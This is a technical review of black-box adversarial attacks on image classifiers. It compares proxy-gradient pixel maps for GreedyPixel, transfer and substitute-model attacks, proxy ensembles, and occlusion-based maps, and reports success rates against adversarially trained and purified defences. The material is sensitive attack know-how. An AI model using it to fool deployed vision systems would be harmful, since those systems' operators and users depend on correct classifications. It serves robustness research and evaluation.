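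Suppose the target's gradient at one pixel is 0.5 for red, −0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue. If the loss is roughly linear, the best pattern lowers red, raises green and lowers blue by ε each, which reduces the loss by about 0.8ε. The 0.8 is the sum from step 2, calculated on the target instead of the proxy. Ranking pixels by the target's sums would therefore put the most useful ones first, and a proxy's ranking helps to the extent that it resembles the target's.

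A random order also works, but more slowly. Suppose four pixels can lower the loss by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the label changes after a total drop of 6. At 8 queries per pixel, taking the largest first takes two pixels, or 16 queries. A random order takes 2.67 pixels on average, or about 21 queries. Going largest first saves only a quarter of the queries because every pixel lowers the loss at least a little.

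### The comparison of maps

Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50, with at most 20,000 queries per picture and a change of at most 4/255 to each colour value.

| Source of the order | Success rate | Average queries | Share of the gap in success closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient | 86.1% | 7,826 | 100% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.0% | 13,152 | 16% |
| Swin | 59.2% | 13,242 | 14% |
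| ResNet-18 | 57.6% | 13,563 | 9% |
| Random | 54.9% | 14,149 | 0% |

The last column shows how much of the gap in success rate between the random order and the target's own map each proxy closed. ConvNeXt, the best proxy, closed 5.1 of 31.2 points, or 16%. It also reduced the average number of queries by 997 out of a possible 6,323, which is also 16%.

On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have only 1,024 pixels, the attack succeeded on every picture with every pixel order, so the orders can be compared only by the number of queries. Against a WideResNet, the attack needed an average of 1,510 queries with the target's own map, 1,997 with the best proxy's map and 2,220 in random order. The best proxy therefore closed 31% of the gap between random order and the target's own map, and the other two proxies closed about a quarter.

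Maps from the best proxies cut the average number of queries by 7% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10, while the target's own map cut it by 45% and 32%. Using another network's map therefore lost most of the savings. This fits the earlier evidence that maps made pixel by pixel agree poorly across networks.

These figures may not apply to ordinary proxies. Every proxy in the comparison was adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool). Wang and colleagues tested no ordinary proxies and used the random order to represent them. That assumes an ordinary network's gradient ranks the target's pixels no better than chance, which seems unlikely when the two networks are similar and were trained on the same photographs.

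### Failed runs and missing error bars

The paper doesn't specify whether its query averages include failed runs, but its results for larger budgets make it possible to work this out. They use the ConvNeXt map on the same target:

| Maximum queries | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 19,598 |
| 100,000 | 98.1% | 21,816 |
| 200,000 | 99.6% | 22,617 |
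| 400,000 | 99.9% | 23,003 |

The averages almost certainly include failed runs. Raising the limit from 50,000 to 100,000 queries added successful runs on another 8.9% of the pictures. If the averages covered only successful runs, these additional runs would have to average about 44,000 queries, which is impossible because none of them had finished within 50,000. If failed runs count at the full budget, the additional runs average about 64,000 queries, which is possible.

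Counting failures this way understates what a good map saves. A run that would have needed 300,000 queries counts as only 20,000, so speeding it up to 30,000 doesn't change the average. Comparing the budgets needed for the same success rate is more informative. With the ConvNeXt map, success rose by about one percentage point per thousand queries between 20,000 and 50,000. If the random order improves at a similar rate, it would need about 25,000 queries to reach the 60% that ConvNeXt's map reached with 20,000, so the map would save roughly a fifth of the budget. The target's own map reached 86.1% with 20,000 queries, while ConvNeXt's needed somewhat under 50,000 to match that.

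The tables have no error bars. If the ConvNeXt and random results came from two separate samples of 1,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.1-point difference would run from about 1 to 9 points, or 3% to 30% of the gap. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both orders ran on the same pictures, but calculating it would require the results for each picture. ConvNeXt's 2.4-point lead over ResNet-18 is too small to show which is the better proxy.

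The size limit matters more than the choice of proxy. Raising the permitted change from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the ConvNeXt map's success rate from 60.0% to 85.8%, nearly the same rate as the target's own map achieved at 4/255. At 16/255, the ConvNeXt map's rate was 97.5%. A 90% success rate for a proxy map therefore means little without the size limit and the success rate for perturbing pixels in random order.

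### What the proxy has to get right

Wang and colleagues argue that the ranking is useful if the proxy's and target's gradients have a positive cosine at each pixel. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, because GreedyPixel uses only the sizes of the proxy's gradient, not the signs. Take a grey picture with two pixels, where each pixel has a single gradient value:

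| Case | Target's gradient | Proxy's gradient | Cosine at each pixel | Proxy's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 3, 1 | −3, −1 | −1 | Correct |
| Same signs, wrong sizes | 3, 1 | 1/3, 1 | 1 | Wrong |

In the reversed case, the proxy's direction is wrong at both pixels, but it still ranks the more sensitive one first. In the other case, both directions are right, but the search starts with the wrong pixel. The cosine over the whole picture doesn't reliably show whether the ranking is right, because it is still 0.6 there.

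Positive alignment may still indicate a good proxy in practice, because two networks that learned similar features would probably agree on both the signs and the sizes of their gradients. But anyone choosing a proxy for GreedyPixel should compare the sizes directly, for example by using an open network as a stand-in target and calculating the rank correlation between the two sets of sums. The share of the target's total gradient size that falls within the proxy's top 5% of pixels would be even more relevant, because at this budget the attack on a 224 × 224 picture never reaches the other pixels.

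### Restricting the search to the marked pixels

GreedyPixel normally works down the whole pixel ranking, but Wang and colleagues also tried restricting it to the top part, which turns the ranking into a mask. When the search reached the cutoff, it returned to the top and adjusted the same pixels again. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Pixels the search could change | Target's own map | Proxy's map |
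|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 50.3% | 29.9% |
| Top 30% | 90.3% | 86.1% |
| Top 50% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Switching from the target's map to the proxy's lowered the success rate by 20 points with a narrow mask, but by only one point with half the picture available. Perfect success with a wide mask, which LMOA may have had, is therefore weak evidence that the proxy found the right pixels. The experiment didn't include random masks of the same sizes, so even the proxy's 97.6% success rate might have had nothing to do with the map.

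The proxy's search had a limit of 20,000 queries, while white-box runs normally had no limit. That difference can hardly explain the gap at 10%, because a full pass over 102 pixels takes only 816 queries, so the limit allowed more than 20 passes.

The picture changes as the attack proceeds, and Wang and colleagues tried recomputing the map after every 100, 300 or 500 pixels and restarting from the top of the new ranking. With updates every 100 pixels, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of pictures using the target's map but only 40.0% using the proxy's. With updates every 500 pixels, the rates were 100% and 98.8%.

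A hundred pixels is about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image, so these results are comparable to those for the narrowest mask. Updating the target's map raised success from 50.3% to 97.4%, which suggests that each new map directed the search to pixels it had not yet changed. Updating the proxy's map raised success only from 29.9% to 40.0%, probably because a perturbation aimed at the target has little effect on the proxy, so the proxy's gradient stays much the same and the search returns to pixels it has already changed. A tester with a fixed proxy would do better to compute the map once and work through all the pixels in ranked order.

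Wang and colleagues also considered maps that mark whole regions, such as attention maps, but rejected them without testing them. They objected that many pixels would share the same priority, so the search would have to process them all before moving on. This is a drawback only if the proxy can predict which pixels within a region matter to the target, because otherwise ranking them individually is no better than shuffling them. Region maps also tend to be more similar across networks, so they could guide the search better.

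### Using the proxy for direction

A proxy's gradient also suggests which way to change each value, and attacks that use this information often save more queries. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-152 as the proxy. Both estimate the target's gradient from random directions, but one tilts those directions towards the proxy's gradient.

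| Target | Average queries without the proxy | With the proxy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 61% |

These averages cover only successful attacks, but the success rates with and without the proxy differed by at most 0.4 points, so the comparison within each row is fair. The averages aren't comparable with GreedyPixel's, which include failures and come from a test with a different size limit. The largest reduction was on ResNet-50, which has nearly the same design as the proxy.

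The saving depended on how much weight the attack gave the proxy. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the attack on ResNet-50 took 635 queries, only 6% fewer than without a proxy. It took 265 when it repeatedly estimated how well the two gradients aligned and adjusted the weight accordingly. On Inception-v3, Cheng and colleagues found that the proxy's gradient became less useful as the attack went on. This may also be why updating GreedyPixel's proxy map didn't help.

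Their theory helps explain why even a poor direction is valuable. Write α for the cosine between the two networks' gradients over the whole picture. With D colour values and q random directions, the best estimate uses the proxy's gradient alone if

α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)

A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 dimensions. In a space that large, a proxy gradient almost at right angles to the classifier's gradient, with a cosine of only 0.026, is still a better guide than 50 random directions, the number that Cheng and colleagues used.

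Under the same theory, a proxy gradient whose cosine with the target's gradient is α = 0.1 recovers α², or 1%, of the target's squared gradient. Fifty random directions over the whole picture recover 0.03%. Using a location map to confine those directions to a quarter of the picture that holds three quarters of the squared gradient raises this to 0.1%, a tenth of what the proxy gradient recovers. The cosine of 0.1 is illustrative, not measured, but the comparison shows how a mediocre direction can help more than a good mask when the search relies on random directions.

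Location can still win if the networks agree about which pixels matter but not about how to change them:

```
pixel              1   2   3   4
target's gradient  3   1   3   1
proxy's gradient   3   1  -3  -1
```

The cosine here is zero, so moving along the proxy's gradient doesn't change the target's loss to first order. The proxy would still rank the pixels perfectly for GreedyPixel. If all four signs were wrong, both kinds of attack would still work, because Cheng and colleagues' method can reverse the proxy's gradient.

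### Comparisons between whole attacks

Wang and colleagues also ran GFCS, the attack by Lord and colleagues that steps along the proxy's gradient. Both attacks used ConvNeXt as the proxy and had the same limits on perturbation size and number of queries.

| Target | GreedyPixel, success (queries) | GFCS, success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.0% (13,152) | 42.2% (12,217) |
| ViT | 37.8% (16,096) | 24.0% (15,769) |
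| VGG-19 | 84.7% (6,662) | 71.5% (6,198) |

The proxy map accounts for only 5.1 points of GreedyPixel's 17.8-point lead over GFCS on ResNet-50. GreedyPixel still beat GFCS when it visited pixels in random order, with a success rate of 54.9%, so the rest of the lead comes from the way it searches. The result is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is more useful for choosing locations than directions. The setting also put GFCS at a disadvantage, since it did far better in its own paper's tests, which used an ordinary proxy and limited the l2 size of the perturbation.

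A better comparison of location and direction uses the target's own gradient. GreedyPixel uses this gradient only to rank the pixels and must find the signs by querying, which gave a success rate of 86.1% within 20,000 queries. APGD, a white-box attack that also follows the gradient's direction, succeeded on 99.9% of the pictures in an average of 2.5 seconds, though it has the further advantage of recomputing the gradient at every step. Even when the target's own gradient ranks the pixels, GreedyPixel still needs thousands of queries.

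The attack uses eight queries per pixel, more than it would need if the loss were linear. In that case, because the tester already knows the current loss, changing one colour at a time would reveal all three signs in three queries. Testing all eight combinations guards against interactions between the colours and lets the attack send the queries in parallel, which helped make it faster than GFCS (26 seconds per picture on ResNet-50, compared with 259). But sending queries in parallel doesn't help if the target's owner limits how many can be sent.

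Attacks that take the whole perturbation from proxies can need far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes BASES, a method that creates a perturbation by minimising a weighted loss over several proxies, and uses the target's outputs only to adjust the weights. With ten proxies, the search has ten variables instead of 150,528. Cai and colleagues report untargeted success above 99% with one or two queries per picture, whereas GreedyPixel uses 13,152. However, BASES only works if some blend of the proxies' perturbations fools the target.

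A proxy's gradient can help even when the target returns only labels. *Guessing Smart* (2018) modifies Boundary Attack by biasing its random changes with prior beliefs about what will work, and one of these biases comes from a proxy's gradient. The combined biases greatly outperformed earlier label-only attacks, and the paper also evaluates each bias separately. Cheng and colleagues point out that the attack sets the proxy's influence in advance instead of adapting it to the target.

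None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of knowing which pixels to change from the effect of knowing whether to raise or lower them, because the attacks also differ in how they search. A cleaner experiment would run the same search twice, once with the magnitudes of the proxy's gradient and random signs, and once with its signs and equal magnitudes.

### Results against defended classifiers

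Wang and colleagues also attacked defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, again with a limit of 4/255. They compared GreedyPixel with AutoAttack, a standard white-box attack that combines several others.

| Defence | AutoAttack | GreedyPixel with a proxy map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, three classifiers | 16.7%, 14.2%, 21.8% | 16.4%, 14.0%, 21.3% |
| Purification | 21.5% | 23.4% |

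Adversarial training worked well against both attacks. GreedyPixel's success rates were within half a point of AutoAttack's, which suggests that the classifiers are robust to changes of this size. If the training had only masked the gradients, GreedyPixel should have done much better, because it doesn't follow the target's gradient. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit on the size of each change, GreedyPixel succeeded between 82.7% and 93.2% of the time.

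Purification uses a diffusion model to clean the picture before classification. The 23.4% may overstate how often the attack defeated this defense, because cleaning can distort a picture enough to change its label. A pure transfer attack called DeCoW succeeded more often against the purified classifier (16.2%) than against the undefended one (8.7%), and Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to distortion.

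They also tested a detector that inspects individual pictures. It flagged 8.5% of GreedyPixel's adversarial examples at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures, so it barely detected the attack. A system that checks for near-duplicate queries might do better.

Cheng and colleagues found that a proxy's direction helped against some defences but not others. With a defence that randomises the input, the proxy raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4%. Randomisation makes the target's outputs noisy but doesn't affect the direction computed on the proxy. Against a denoiser, the proxy raised the success rate only from 50.3% to 51.4%.

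On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues found that advanced black-box attacks had little success even against simple adversarially trained classifiers. BASES had achieved near-perfect results with one or two queries, but it succeeded only 1.26% of the time against the most robust models. Adversarially trained proxies raised this to 12.55%.

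## What makes one proxy a better stand-in than another?

The best proxy in the GreedyPixel comparison closed only 16% of the gap between a random order and the target's own map, so a better proxy could still save many queries. Most research on choosing a proxy is about transfer attacks, which take the whole perturbation from the proxy, and the results may not hold for maps. A transferred perturbation depends mainly on the signs of the proxy's gradient, while an input-gradient map depends only on the gradient's magnitudes, so a network could supply good perturbations but a poor map, or the reverse.

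### Adversarial training and sparse maps

All the proxies that Wang and colleagues compared were adversarially trained. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training first searches for the perturbation δ, within a size limit ε, that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed picture:

minimise over the weights: average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ]

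Close to a picture, the loss is roughly linear with some gradient g. The worst perturbation moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total rise of

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the l1 size of the gradient (the sum of its absolute values), which favours gradients with a few large values. Suppose a linear classifier needs a score difference of 1 between two classes and can use two pixels. The first pixel's brightness differs by 1 between the classes and the second's by 0.8. Using only the first pixel takes a weight of 1, using only the second takes 1.25, and any mixture takes a total weight in between, so the l1 penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the first. If the training perturbations had an l2 limit instead, the penalty would be on the gradient's l2 size, which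 is smallest with weights of 0.61 and 0.49, so the map would mark both pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the number of training pictures and the width of the network grow, while ε and the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) shrink at matching rates. Some sequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

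(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data) + α × (complexity of f)

where α is the limit of the ratio of weight decay to ε.

The proof requires α to be finite and above zero, the loss to change at a limited rate, and the data's density to be continuous and positive throughout the region considered. Real photographs fit the last condition poorly because most possible grids of pixels look like noise. The objective in the proof also matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to deeper networks and more classes, but they don't prove it.

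Their experiments on deeper networks support the theory. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a larger ε led to sparser gradients. One of their measures, the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold, would also rise if the whole gradient shrank, which wouldn't change the ranking of pixels. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the values' relative sizes, and ranges from 0 when all are equally large to 1 when only one isn't zero. As the theory predicts, Hoyer sparsity also rose with ε, but training against l2 perturbations didn't raise it.

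Adversarial training can have only a modest effect on sparsity. In two-layer networks classifying frogs and ships, Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after adversarial training. Gaussian noise would score about 0.21 over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. In the ImageNet network, very few gradient values were exactly zero, so the non-zero rule would still keep almost the whole picture.

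An l1 penalty explains why a map has few peaks, but not why they tend to lie on the object. Lunk and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training made maps focus more on shapes and contours. A likely reason is that a perturbation of size ε can erase a faint texture but not a strong outline, so the network learns to rely on the outline.

The concentration of the target's own sensitivity limits how much a proxy map can help, however sparse the map is. If the target's gradient values followed a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, the largest 5% in magnitude would make up only 15% of the total magnitude, and no ordering could select 5% with a larger share. An adversarially trained target would probably have a more concentrated gradient, so a good map could help more against it.

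### Do robust networks agree on where to look?

Sparse maps agree only if their few peaks coincide. In the two-pixel example, two networks with an l1 penalty would both select the first pixel. But if the pixels were equally informative, the l1 penalty alone would let one network select the first and the other the second, giving two perfectly sparse maps with no peak in common.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested whether networks grow more alike as training makes them more robust. It used l2 perturbations and compared networks with the same level of robustness. On ordinary pictures, the networks' predictions agreed less as robustness rose. Their internal representations became more similar on ImageNet but showed no consistent trend on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

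A second test is closer to what an attention map measures. Klabunde and colleagues altered a picture of one class until a network represented it almost like a picture of another class. The altered picture contains mainly the features that this network uses. When they gave such pictures to other networks, the predictions agreed more as robustness rose. Robust networks therefore seem to share more of the features they rely on, though this doesn't show that they look for them in the same parts of a picture.

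Klabunde and colleagues traced the differing predictions on ordinary pictures to the final classification layer, and retraining that layer brought the predictions closer together. A class activation map takes its weights from the same layer, so two robust networks could have similar features and still produce different maps.

None of these comparisons pairs a robust proxy with an ordinary target. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) does compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, measuring how far two networks are unaffected by the same changes to a picture. On CIFAR-10, pairs of adversarially trained networks scored highly even when their architectures differed, but the scores for pairs of ResNets dropped when only one was adversarially trained.

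Gradients show a similar mismatch. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied why perturbations transfer better from proxies adversarially trained with a small ε than from ordinary proxies, while a large ε makes transfer worse. They attribute this to two opposing effects of adversarial training. It makes the proxy smoother, meaning its gradient changes less from one point to the next, which helps transfer. But it also lowers the cosine similarity between the proxy's gradient and that of an ordinarily trained target, probably because the proxy learns from perturbed pictures unlike any in the original data.

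The trade-off looks worse for a map. A transfer attack follows the proxy's gradient over many steps, so it benefits from a smooth proxy, whose gradient stays valid along the way. GreedyPixel computes the gradient only once, at the original picture, so it benefits less. If adversarial training also makes the gradient's sizes less similar to the target's, even a mildly robust proxy could be a poor choice against an ordinary target. Zhang and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which depends on both signs and sizes, so their results don't show whether the sizes alone become less similar.

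They also found that common forms of data augmentation, such as blending training pictures or blanking out parts of them, lowered gradient similarity. The augmentations that produced the most accurate proxies gave the worst transfer, so the most accurate network available isn't necessarily the best proxy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes to them, was particularly good at raising gradient similarity, and may train better proxies for attention maps than adversarial training does.

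### When robust proxies produce better perturbations

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the clearest figures for robust proxies. They built a collection of 36 architectures. For this test, they made perturbations on four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet pictures, so lower figures mean better transfer.

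| Proxy's training | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was 13.16% with robust proxies and targets, against 32.88% with ordinary ones. That comparison changes the target as well as the proxy, and adversarially trained networks tend to be less accurate even on clean pictures. With the same targets, robust proxies lowered accuracy more than ordinary proxies did, by 35 points on robust targets but only 6 on ordinary ones. The robust proxies were trained with an ε of only 2/255, so the small gain on ordinary targets is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a little robustness helps.

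The perturbations could change each value by up to 16/255, four times the limit in GreedyPixel's main ImageNet test. The attack also used only the sign of each value's update. The results are therefore strong evidence that robust networks share useful directions, but they don't measure whether the proxy's largest gradients fall on the target's most sensitive pixels.

Awad and colleagues explain the transfer by shared regions. In their examples, the map of an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 highlights an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version's map highlights feather texture and patches of background. They made the maps with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a black picture to the real one. They compared the maps by eye, with no overlap score and no control. A robust proxy is a sensible choice against a target known to be robust, but its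 benefit for maps remains a prediction.

### Knowing the target's data and labels

A proxy trained on the same pictures and classes as the target has an advantage, but a real attacker may not have such a proxy. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 published attacks, and most evaluations of these attacks used proxies that shared both training data and labels with the target.

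To measure the advantage, they collected about two million pictures from online services and trained proxies on a cleaned subset with 2, 14 or 25 classes. They then trained a generator to make perturbations that fooled a group of proxies, and tested the perturbations on target models, which were standard ImageNet networks. The table shows the average fall in the targets' accuracy. In the last column, the proxies were also standard ImageNet networks.

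| Group of proxies | Separate data, 14 classes | Separate data, 25 classes | Shared data, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

The ImageNet proxies lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 points more than the 25-class proxies did. Sharing pictures doesn't explain all of this difference, because the ImageNet proxies also had 40 times as many classes and far more training data. The number of classes seems to matter by itself. With only two classes, the first group lowered accuracy by 33.6%, about 20 points less than with 25. But more classes also meant more training pictures, and the last group did slightly better with 14 classes than with 25.

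Jalwana and colleagues also show maps from networks with different numbers of classes. The maps differ considerably, and those from networks with more classes mark the important parts of the object better. A network that only has to separate tanks from everything else might do well by detecting a desert background, whereas one that must also recognise police vans and trucks is more likely to use features of the vehicle itself. The maps are unscored examples, so they support this mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

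LMOA, PICA and GreedyPixel all tested ImageNet proxies against ImageNet targets, so their results describe a favourable case. The map would probably be less faithful to a service trained on private pictures with its own labels. The 4 to 14 points can't be used to estimate how much less, because they measure accuracy lost under a transferred perturbation, not the position of a mask or the number of queries saved.

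### Training the proxy on the target's answers

An attacker who lacks the target's training data can use substitute training, which involves sending the target many pictures, recording the labels it returns, and training the proxy to give the same labels. Papernot and colleagues did this with handwritten digits and traffic signs in *Practical black-box attacks against machine learning* (2017). Substitute training also gives the proxy the target's list of labels, or at least those the target returned, so the attacker can draw an attention map for the right class.

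The main drawback is the number of queries. Jalwana and colleagues reduced it by choosing pictures close to the target's decision boundary. They used a robust network to alter a picture of, say, an aircraft carrier until it resembled a truck. They then repeatedly halved the size of the change and asked the target for a label, until they had two similar pictures with different labels.

With 10,000 samples per class, this improved the fooling rate by 5.1 points over transfer without queries. A simpler method that blended pairs of photographs gained about 3.5 points and needed 100,000 samples per class. Both tests used proxies with two classes. At 10,000 samples per class, imitating a target with 1,000 classes would take ten million samples. But the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of pictures attacked, so imitation makes more sense for a large test than for a single picture.

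A proxy that matches the target's labels may not have a similar map, because networks can give the same answers while relying on different pixels. Pairs of images on opposite sides of the target's decision boundary are more informative, because the proxy can match both labels only if its output changes along the line between them. But each pair tests only one direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. There is some evidence that imitation improves the map, since distillation from a convolutional network made a transformer's map more useful on VGG-19 and ResNet-50. However, neither was the network the transformer had imitated, and distillation usually uses the original training data, which an outside attacker lacks.

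### Combining several proxies

A tester who doesn't know which proxy is closest to the target can combine several. Averaging their maps favours regions on which they agree, while taking the union of their masks keeps every region that any of them marks. Suppose three proxies rate four regions of equal size:

```
region      1     2     3     4
proxy A    1.0   0.8   0     0
proxy B    1.0   0     0.6   0
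proxy C    0.9   0.7   0     0
average    0.97  0.50  0.20  0
```

Each proxy marks half the picture, and their union covers regions 1 to 3, or three quarters of it. Keeping only the top two regions of the average limits the mask to half the picture but drops region 3, which would be a mistake if the target resembled proxy B. Using the average to set a priority order would move region 3 later instead of dropping it.

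If k masks each cover a share p of the picture independently, their union covers

1 − (1 − p)^k

If three proxies produced independent masks that each covered 20% of the pixels, the union would cover 49%. If each mask had a 40% chance of missing an important region, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time. Real proxies make similar mistakes, so the union would be smaller but would miss important regions more often.

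Taking the union of masks produces a larger mask, which can cancel the benefit. For a search that estimates gradients from random directions, going from 20% of the picture to 49% helps only if the union contains about 2.4 times as much of the target's squared gradient as the single mask. If the single mask already contains more than 41% of it, no union of that size can do better. Unions therefore suit testers who mainly want to avoid failed attacks, while those with few queries are better off using averages.

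Before averaging the maps, the tester should also put them on a common scale, or the map with the largest values will dominate. Replacing each map's values with ranks does this and also keeps a sparse map's tall peaks from outweighing a flatter map. With input gradients, the tester should also remove the signs first, or opposite gradients at the same pixel will cancel out.

The evidence for using several proxies comes from perturbations. In the two-class experiments by Jalwana and colleagues, target accuracy fell by 20.5% with one proxy, 23.0% with two and 33.6% with three. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a theoretical reason by proving an upper limit on how badly a perturbation can be expected to do against an unknown target. The limit falls as the number of proxies grows. It rises if a slight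 change to the perturbation stops it from working on the proxies, or if the proxies' weaknesses differ from those of the likely targets.

An attacker can't measure how much a proxy differs from an unknown target, so Zheng and colleagues try to cover the likely targets with a varied set of proxies. They use convolutional and transformer-like networks, each with ordinary and adversarial training, and save several versions of each during training. Their attack beat 23 others on standard tests, and both the variety of proxies and the protection against small perturbations contributed to its success.

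*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) also supports combining proxies with different architectures. It compared 69 architectures by how well attacks transferred between them, and found that changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the random starting weights or training settings. Retrained copies of one network would therefore add less variety than networks with different architectures.

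Part of the theory could apply to masks. If the loss is the share of a network's squared gradient that a fixed mask misses, then how far its average over the likely targets can exceed its average over the proxies is limited by how much the two groups of networks differ. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, and the limit is loose when the groups differ a lot. There is also less reason to use varied proxies when the tester knows something about the target. If the target is probably an ordinary convolutional network, adding robust transformers to an average could push the best proxy's pixels down the ranking.

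If the target returns scores, the tester can compare proxies directly by estimating the share of the target's squared gradient inside each mask. With 100 random patterns for each of four masks and 100 for the whole picture, this takes about 500 queries per picture. Ten pictures would take 5,000 queries, a quarter of GreedyPixel's maximum for a single ImageNet picture. The tester could then use the best proxy for the remaining pictures.

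## Can the map come from the target's own answers, or be dispensed with?

A proxy map requires no queries to the target, but it may mark regions that the target doesn't use. A tester can avoid this mismatch by hiding parts of the picture and recording how the target's scores change. This maps the target itself but requires queries, and each new picture needs a new map. Other attacks skip the map and find the pixels by search.

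### Hiding one region at a time

To make an occlusion map, the tester covers one region at a time, queries the target, and records how far its confidence in the current label falls. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a version with a 64 × 64 window that moves in steps of 8 pixels. On a 224 × 224 picture, the window has 21 positions in each direction, so the map takes 441 queries, plus one for the uncovered picture. A grid of 7 × 7 non-overlapping squares takes only 50 queries, including the one for the uncovered picture.

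Suppose a picture has four regions. The target's confidence is 0.1 when all four are covered, and the regions add 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 when visible. Covering each region in turn lowers the confidence by exactly those amounts, so one query on the full picture and four on the covered versions give a perfect map.

Covering one region at a time fails when either of two regions is enough for the target. If the target's confidence is 0.9 whenever region 1 or region 2 is visible, covering either one alone changes nothing, so the map is blank. This is probably a bigger problem with older convolutional networks, which Jiang and colleagues found to be more disjunctive in this sense.

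### Averaging over random masks

RISE hides a random half of the picture at a time. A region's value is the target's average confidence over the masks that leave that region visible:

S(r) = 1/(N × E[M]) × Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) × M_i(r)

Here N is the number of masks, and M_i(r) is 1 if mask i keeps region r and 0 if it hides the region. f(x ⊙ M_i) is the target's confidence on the masked picture, and E[M] is the average share of the picture that a mask keeps.

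In the four-region example, there are six ways to keep two regions:

| Regions kept | Target's confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.2 |

Region 1 appears in the first three rows, so its value is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70. The other regions get 0.50, 0.43 and 0.37, which is the right order. The method also works on the target for which either region 1 or region 2 is enough. If that target's confidence is 0.1 when both are hidden, regions 1 and 2 each get 0.90, and regions 3 and 4 each get 0.63.

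With too few masks, luck affects the map. If the tester draws only the masks "1 and 4" and "2 and 3", region 4 gets 0.6, the same as region 1, because the two regions appear only in the same mask.

RISE flips a coin to decide whether to keep each cell of a coarse grid. Under this scheme, the true values of regions 3 and 4 are 0.55 and 0.50. With N masks, the typical error in the estimated gap between them is about 0.80/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many masks.

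| Masks | Typical error in the gap of 0.05 | Chance of ranking region 4 above region 3 | Same chance, with the average score subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 27% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.040 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.013 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

RISE divides by the expected number of masks that keep a region, so a region that happens to be kept more often gets a higher value. Subtracting the average score from every score before applying the formula takes little computation and removes most of this error without changing the true ranking. The last column shows the improvement.

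For real pictures, Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks on a 7 × 7 grid, enlarged them by interpolation, and shifted each by a random amount. They avoided hiding pixels independently because that could itself act like an adversarial perturbation and would require many more masks. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some maps were still noisy. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses 4,000 masks.

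RISE's extra queries produce a better map. On ResNet-50, the insertion score was 0.727 for RISE, 0.677 for Grad-CAM on the same network, and 0.662 for the sliding window. But RISE used about 18 times as many queries as the sliding window. The window's score was close to Grad-CAM's, even though the method had no access to the network's internals. The comparison didn't include a random or centred map.

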